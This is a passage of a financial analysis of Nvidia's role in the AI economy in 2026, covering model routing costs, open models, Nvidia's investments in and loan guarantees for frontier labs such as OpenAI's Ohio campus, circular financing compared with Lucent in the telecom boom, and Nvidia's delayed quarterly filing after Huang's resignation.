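Using only Ergo saves $90 but leaves 20 more tasks unsolved, so it is worthwhile only if a person can deal with each of those for less than $4.50. An engineer who costs $100 an hour would have under three minutes per task. The last row is much more attractive, but it assumes that Opus can solve everything Ergo can and that automatic tests catch the failures. Software that does this kind of sorting is called a router. Blake reports that AT&T used one to cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56%, almost the same as the 55% in the table. AT&T wants open models to handle 60% to 70% of its work, up from 40%.

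Anthropic would lose 65% of its revenue from this customer, although the customer would get the same work done. To make up the loss, Anthropic would have to find nearly three times as many tasks.

### Huang's answer on open models

Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked Huang on the August call whether open models were good or bad for Nvidia. Huang said that the world needs both open and closed models, that nearly all open models run on Nvidia's chips, and that "so long as models succeed, I'm very happy." (Amazon could run Ergo on its own Trainium chips instead.)

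The answer protects the revenue of Nvidia and the clouds that rent out its chips, but not that of OpenAI or Anthropic. Serving customers took about 18% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so in the example with 100 tasks, $100 of Opus tokens pays for about $18 of chip time. After the switch, $35 of Opus tokens pays for about $6. If competition between hosts means that nearly all of the $10 for Ergo also goes on chip time, total spending on chips to serve customers falls only from about $18 to about $16, while Anthropic loses $65 of its $100 in revenue.

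Nvidia could lose revenue from training. Anthropic spent another 37% of its revenue on research, training and other compute, or $37 of the original $100. If it kept to that share after its revenue from the customer fell to $35, it could spend only $13. The customer's 100 tasks would then support about $29 of compute, including training, instead of $55. Cheaper tokens may lead customers to buy so many more that demand for chips grows anyway, as it did in Bain's figures. Otherwise, Nvidia would need the companies that make open models to spend more on training, and they have much less token revenue to pay for it.

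## Nvidia as investor in and guarantor of its customers

Nvidia helps finance purchases of its chips rather than relying on token sales alone to pay for them. By August 2026 it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, agreed to cover part of OpenAI's rent if OpenAI can't pay, and lined up six investment firms to raise hundreds of billions more. It is odd that buyers need this help if compute turns into revenue as readily as Huang claims.

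Kress answered on the August call that the labs have customers but lack credit. The owner of a new data center wants a tenant that will sign for decades and almost certainly won't default, and a young lab that loses money can't offer that. Nvidia had already warned investors in its annual filing in February that companies with little capital might struggle to finance large projects, which could slow AI adoption and hurt Nvidia's sales.

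A lender and a chip seller can also make opposite decisions about a lab even when they agree on its chances. Suppose both think the lab has a one in five chance of failing within a year and repaying nothing. A bank that lends it $100 at 8% gains $8 if the lab survives and loses $100 if it doesn't, for an average loss of $13.60. Nvidia makes about $72 of gross profit when it sells $100 of equipment. If it guarantees the whole purchase, the guarantee costs it $20 on average, leaving it $52 ahead, provided the lab couldn't have bought the equipment without help. Nvidia would come out ahead on average as long as the chance of failure was below 72%.

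So Nvidia's support doesn't show that it privately doubts its customers. But other lenders shouldn't treat it as a sign of confidence either, because Nvidia could profitably back a lab it expected to fail. Competition also gives Nvidia a reason to offer support. Google and Broadcom already help Anthropic pay for chips that compete with Nvidia's, and a supplier that refused to do the same might lose the order.

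Nvidia's good credit means that its guarantee can save these customers a lot of interest. In June it sold $25 billion of bonds paying between 4.25% and 5.625%, while CoreWeave pays an average of 7.9% on its debt. If a guarantee from Nvidia lowers the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by three percentage points, the borrower saves $300 million a year. The guarantee transfers the risk of default to Nvidia without reducing it.

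### Who loses if a lab can't pay

Kress described four kinds of support for the labs, in addition to the guaranteed minimum income that Nvidia offers some neoclouds.

| Support | Size | What Nvidia provides | Who loses if the lab can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments in frontier labs | Nearly $50 billion | Cash in exchange for a stake | Nvidia and the other shareholders |
| Financing platforms | Over $500 billion planned | Help in raising outside money | The outside investors, unless Nvidia agrees to share their losses |
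| Ohio site for OpenAI | Up to $105 billion | A guarantee of part of the rent and power payments | Nvidia up to its limit, then the landlord and its lenders |
| Another frontier lab | Nearly 2 gigawatts | Credit support | Nvidia up to its limit, then the lenders |

Shareholders get paid after everyone else in a bankruptcy, so Nvidia could lose its whole investment in a lab that failed. On the August call, Huang said his only regret was that he hadn't invested more, and sooner. Kress called the investments a small fraction of the free cash flow Nvidia expected over the same period, but didn't say which period. According to the quarterly filing Nvidia (2026) published that day, the company spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July. That was 61% of its $70.0 billion of free cash flow, a large share, though some of those companies aren't labs. Nvidia spent another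 $45.3 billion buying back its own shares and paying dividends, so its total spending on investments and shareholder payouts exceeded its free cash flow.

The six firms behind the financing platforms are Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. They mostly invest other people's money, including pension savings, so their clients would bear the losses. Five hundred billion dollars would pay for the Nvidia equipment in 12.5 gigawatts of data centers, about as much as the 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute OpenAI has committed to or plans to use. Kress didn't say on the call how much of the risk, if any, Nvidia would keep.

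Kress did not name the other lab, but she said it had also secured a substantial amount of Nvidia compute without any help. This suggests that its credit is better than OpenAI's or that it is asking for less.

### The Ohio site

The largest promise is for the Portsmouth campus in Ohio, where SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is to build data centers and lease them to OpenAI. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for the 10-gigawatt campus, plus $350 billion in financing for the chips. By mid-August the guarantee had dropped to under $120 billion, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026).

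The amount per gigawatt hardly changed between the July proposal and the August agreement, although Nvidia seems to have become more cautious. The proposal came to $25 billion per gigawatt, and the agreement has a limit of $105 billion for 4.25 gigawatts, or $24.7 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts, which would raise the total to about $199 billion at the same rate.

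SB Energy will build the site in nine phases. Nvidia's guarantee for each phase starts when OpenAI's lease on it begins and shrinks over the 20 years of the lease. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia must cover defined portions of the rent and power payments, though not the full cost of the site. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a high enough credit rating. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

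That exclusivity may be worth more to Nvidia than the guarantee costs. Filling 4.25 gigawatts with Vera Rubin machines would bring in $170 billion in revenue and, at a 72% margin, about $122 billion in gross profit, more than the $105 billion limit. Later upgrades would add to that, and the agreement should keep OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, off most of the site. But OpenAI might have bought much of this equipment anyway and installed it elsewhere, in which case Nvidia has taken on the risk for a smaller benefit.

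The timing is awkward for Huang's claim because the guarantee will start to matter just when the conditions that make compute so profitable might have ended. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which begins at the end of January 2028, and Kress's forecast of a chip shortage runs only to that month. The guarantee will then last for two decades.

### The reported $118 billion

Nvidia's latest quarterly filing, for the three months to July, puts its maximum exposure to guarantees at $108.5 billion, made up of the $105 billion for Ohio and $3.5 billion for neoclouds' leases. In November, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) gave a maximum of $118 billion, with the same $105 billion connected to OpenAI. Other guarantees must therefore have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. The support for the unnamed lab could explain some of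 the increase, because July's figures didn't list it separately. Nvidia missed the deadline for filing its October report, so investors can't yet check the $118 billion against it.

Both totals are the most Nvidia might have to pay, and it had paid nothing by 25 October. Spread over 20 years, $118 billion is about $6 billion a year, roughly Nvidia's weekly operating profit in the October quarter.

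Larger totals also circulate. Arya added up about $500 billion of commitments on the August call, Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, counted $581 billion including shares that Nvidia already owned, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, gives $540 billion for October. These figures mix support for customers with ordinary purchasing. In July, $279 billion of Nvidia's commitments were for memory, manufacturing and other supplies. The part that helps customers and other AI companies was closer to $190 billion:

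- $108.5 billion in guarantees
- $36 billion in agreements to pay for neocloud capacity that nobody else rents
- $20 billion in data center leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to others
- $25 billion in promised investments in labs, infrastructure financiers and other private companies

### Ten billion dollars around the loop

Critics call these arrangements circular because some of Nvidia's money comes back to it as sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab that has no customers yet. The lab rents machines from a cloud company, which buys them from Nvidia for $10 billion. The machines have the same economics as the $100 machine in the earlier examples, so they rent for $3 billion a year, cost $0.4 billion a year to run and last five years. Nvidia spends $2.5 billion making them. The table leaves out interest, tax and staff.

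| First year, in billions of dollars | Nvidia | Cloud | Lab | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | −10.0 | | +10.0 | 0 |
| Sale of the machines | +10.0 | −10.0 | | 0 |
| Rent | | +3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Making and running the machines | −2.5 | −0.4 | | −2.9 |
| **Change in cash** | **−2.5** | **−7.4** | **+7.0** | **−2.9** |
| **Reported profit** | **+7.5** | **+0.6** | **−3.0** | **+5.1** |

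Together the three companies report a profit of $5.1 billion, although no outsider has paid them anything and they have $2.9 billion less cash. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and a $7.5 billion gross profit. The investment doesn't reduce that profit, because Nvidia records its stake in the lab as an asset. The cloud spreads the cost of the machines over five years, so it reports a small profit too. If the three were a single company, it would report no revenue and a loss of $0.9 billion, made up of the running costs and a fifth of the cost of making the machines.

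None of this is fraudulent, because the machines exist, the cloud has a real tenant, and Nvidia owns part of the lab. But the profit has value only if the lab eventually finds customers.

The lab's $10 billion covers three years and four months of rent. Renting the machines for all five years costs $15 billion, so at least $5 billion has to come from someone else. To keep going without new investors, the lab needs enough revenue to pay the rent and all its other costs. Anthropic roughly broke even in the September quarter with $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute. At that ratio, a lab with $3 billion of annual rent needs a little over $5 billion a year from customers. If it never earns that much and closes, Nvidia loses its $10 billion stake, but the revenue it reported in the first year stays in its accounts.

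If new investors value the lab at twice the old price, Nvidia can also record a $10 billion gain on its stake. Gains on shares added $7.8 billion to its profit in the July quarter, about 11% of its pre-tax profit, and $23.7 billion over the half-year. Nvidia's stakes in its own customers, which The Next Web credits for the quarter's gain, account for only part of it, since Nvidia also owns shares in companies such as the chipmaker Intel. The gains had mostly disappeared by the October quarter, when Nvidia's operating profit was $77.5 billion and its net income $65.3 billion. At its usual tax rate, those figures leave room for only $1 billion or $2 billion of other income.

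Nvidia's investment in Anthropic is a real case similar to the example. Nvidia announced with its February results that it was investing in Anthropic, which was expanding on Microsoft's Azure cloud using Nvidia systems. The big difference is that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion from customers in the September quarter. That money could pay most of its compute bill, though nobody can trace which dollar paid for which chip.

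The investments are also too small to explain Nvidia's growth. Kress said that 70% of AI venture funding in general goes to compute. If the labs spent that share of Nvidia's nearly $50 billion on compute, and all of it went back to Nvidia, Nvidia would receive $35 billion. That is at most 8% of its revenue for the fiscal year to January 2027, which should be about $424 billion. Guarantees could matter more, because they let Nvidia make a large purchase possible without putting in cash upfront.

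### Lucent and the telecom boom

Nvidia's critics usually cite the telecom boom of the late 1990s as a precedent. New phone and internet companies were racing to build fiber-optic networks, and equipment makers such as Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent their customers money to buy the equipment. Lucent, the largest American maker, had agreed to provide about $8 billion in customer financing by 2000. One customer, Winstar, had a credit line of up to $2 billion from Lucent and went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent's revenue fell from about $29 billion in fiscal 2000 to $12 billion in 2002, and its shares fell from a peak of more than $80 to less than $1.

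The loss of orders hurt Lucent more than the bad loans did. Customers had borrowed money to buy far more equipment than they needed, so they stopped ordering when the lending stopped. The loans had made demand look stronger than it was, and Lucent had expanded to meet it.

Nvidia's support is larger relative to sales than Lucent's was. Lucent's $8 billion of support was about 28% of its revenue. Nvidia's $190 billion of commitments and the nearly $50 billion it has already invested in the labs together equal about 57% of its expected revenue for the year. But Nvidia can afford losses that Lucent couldn't, because its operating margin was 67% in the October quarter and its guarantees would fall due over many years.

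In response to the charge of circular financing, Kress said that AI is a once-in-history change in computing, that the labs' customers are real and their use is growing fast, and that Nvidia's "risk is limited" because it can redeploy the chips to others. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) presents the 70% growth forecast as another answer to the critics. It isn't a very good answer, because the critics are asking where the buyers get their money, and Lucent's sales were growing too.

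Real demand doesn't ensure that a company can cover its debts. Internet traffic roughly doubled every year through the telecom crash, but demand and prices were still too low to cover the debts of the companies that had built the networks. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a better position than Winstar was, since both have tens of billions of dollars in revenue and Anthropic roughly breaks even. But OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months that autumn, and OpenAI is the customer that Nvidia has guaranteed most heavily.

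### Would anyone want the chips in a downturn?

If one lab failed in the market of late 2026, Nvidia could probably find new tenants quickly. Every cloud was full, by Kress's account, and rents were rising even for old chips. The nine phases in Ohio average less than half a gigawatt each, so an early default would leave little space to fill. Filling the site would be harder if the lab defaulted after all nine were running, because the full 4.25 gigawatts are two and a half times the capacity that CoreWeave was running in September. Still, Nvidia's forecast implies that it will sell equipment for about 17 gigawatts in fiscal 2028, so in a growing market, buyers might take the whole site in a few months.

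In a general downturn, other labs and clouds would also have idle chips. Someone would rent the Ohio machines if the price were low enough, but that price would affect Nvidia and the chips' owner very differently. The $105 billion comes to 40 cents per GPU-hour when spread evenly over 20 years and the site's 1.5 million GPUs. The chips themselves cost about $2.59 per GPU-hour if their owner writes them off over five years.

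If rents fell to $1 an hour, from somewhere between $6 and $11 for Blackwell chips in December 2026, a new tenant's payments would still cover the 40 cents, and Nvidia might lose little or nothing on its guarantee. (This ignores any part of the rent and power bill that the guarantee doesn't cover, and the months without a tenant.) The owners of the chips would have 60 cents left to cover $2.59. So Kress's statement about limited risk looks reasonable for the Ohio guarantee, but in this scenario the outside investors who finance the chips would lose most of their money.

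Redeployment also doesn't add to Nvidia's new sales, and may well reduce them. After the telecom crash, dealers sold nearly new networking equipment from bankrupt companies at a fraction of its original price, and its buyers had less reason to order from Cisco. Each Ohio chip that moved to a new customer in a downturn might similarly replace an order for a new chip.

Nvidia would then also have supplies it didn't need. Its July filing lists $87 billion of supply commitments for fiscal 2028 and another $88 billion for fiscal 2029. It can cancel or reschedule some of them, in certain cases at a cost. Cisco wrote off $2.2 billion of unwanted inventory in 2001 after ordering parts for growth that didn't come. In a severe downturn, the supply commitments and the lost sales would probably hurt Nvidia more than its guarantees.

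### A quarter of next year's business

Kress said that labs that Nvidia expects to support with its balance sheet would contribute roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. She said the rest of the compute Nvidia ships would be used by investment-grade companies or customers backed by one.

A quarter is a large share of next year's growth. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia raised its fiscal 2028 growth forecast from about 70% to about 75%. On revenue of $424 billion this year, that implies about $741 billion next year.

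| Fiscal 2028, from Nvidia's forecasts | Revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Whole business | $741 billion | 75% |
| Without the labs that Nvidia supports | $556 billion | 31% |

The second row shows the worst case, in which those labs buy nothing. They would surely buy something without Nvidia's help, and while chips are short, other customers would buy some of the chips they didn't. But the difference between 75% and 31% shows how much of the expected growth comes from customers whose credit alone may not be good enough.

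The other three-quarters also depends partly on the labs. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle count as far safer customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than 40% of the backlog at each of them, by the rough estimate given earlier. If the two labs cut back, Amazon could still pay for chips it had already ordered, but it would have less reason to order more. Investors can use Kress's division to judge who is likely to pay Nvidia, but it is much less useful for judging whose demand lies behind the orders.

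Nvidia now gives even investment-grade customers between 90 days and a year to pay for some large orders. Tunguz notes that the average time Nvidia waits for payment rose from 45 to 60 days. Longer terms for a company like Microsoft carry little risk of default, but they mean Nvidia is also financing its strongest customers for a few months at a time.

### The results, the resignation and the late filing

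In its next results, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter, well above its forecast of $108 billion. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports a forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter. Kerravala adds that hyperscalers got Vera Rubin machines into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell. This speed matters to Huang's claim because an owner earns nothing from a machine until it runs. The other results show that buyers still wanted more chips, but not whether those buyers will earn their money back.

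By then, Huang had resigned. Nvidia announced his departure on 12 November, and its chair, Harvey Jones, said it followed the disclosure of personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Kress became interim chief executive. On 17 November Jones said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, but it reinstated him six days later. His departure doesn't show whether compute brings in revenue. If anything, Kress's decision to raise the forecast without him suggests that customers' orders didn't depend on who was running Nvidia.

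Nvidia's shares fell by more than 36% in the month to 17 November, Oreskovic reports. Investors may have sold because they had lost faith in AI spending or because they worried only about Nvidia's management, and it's impossible to tell which from the share price alone. Rents for Blackwell chips rose over roughly the same period, so a sudden collapse in demand for compute probably didn't cause the fall.

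Nvidia's financial reporting problems could matter more. On 4 December it told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that it couldn't file its October report on time. *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that this was the first such delay since 2006 and that the shares fell 7.8%. Nvidia said it had a material weakness in its internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors out of its accounts, because senior managers had set a poor example and hadn't reported relationships as its policy requires. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) adds that the earlier approval of those controls by PwC, the auditor, no longer holds. *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026) reports that Huang's testimony to Congress was a factor in the delay.

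Nvidia says the weakness concerns its managers' conduct, not its sales figures. But Nvidia's accounts are the main source for what it has promised its customers, and the missing report should give the updated terms of its guarantees. The SEC has also reportedly opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, though the inquiry's focus isn't public. An inquiry into how Nvidia records sales to companies it finances could change the evidence for Huang's claim a good deal, but one into the executives' undisclosed relationships probably wouldn't.
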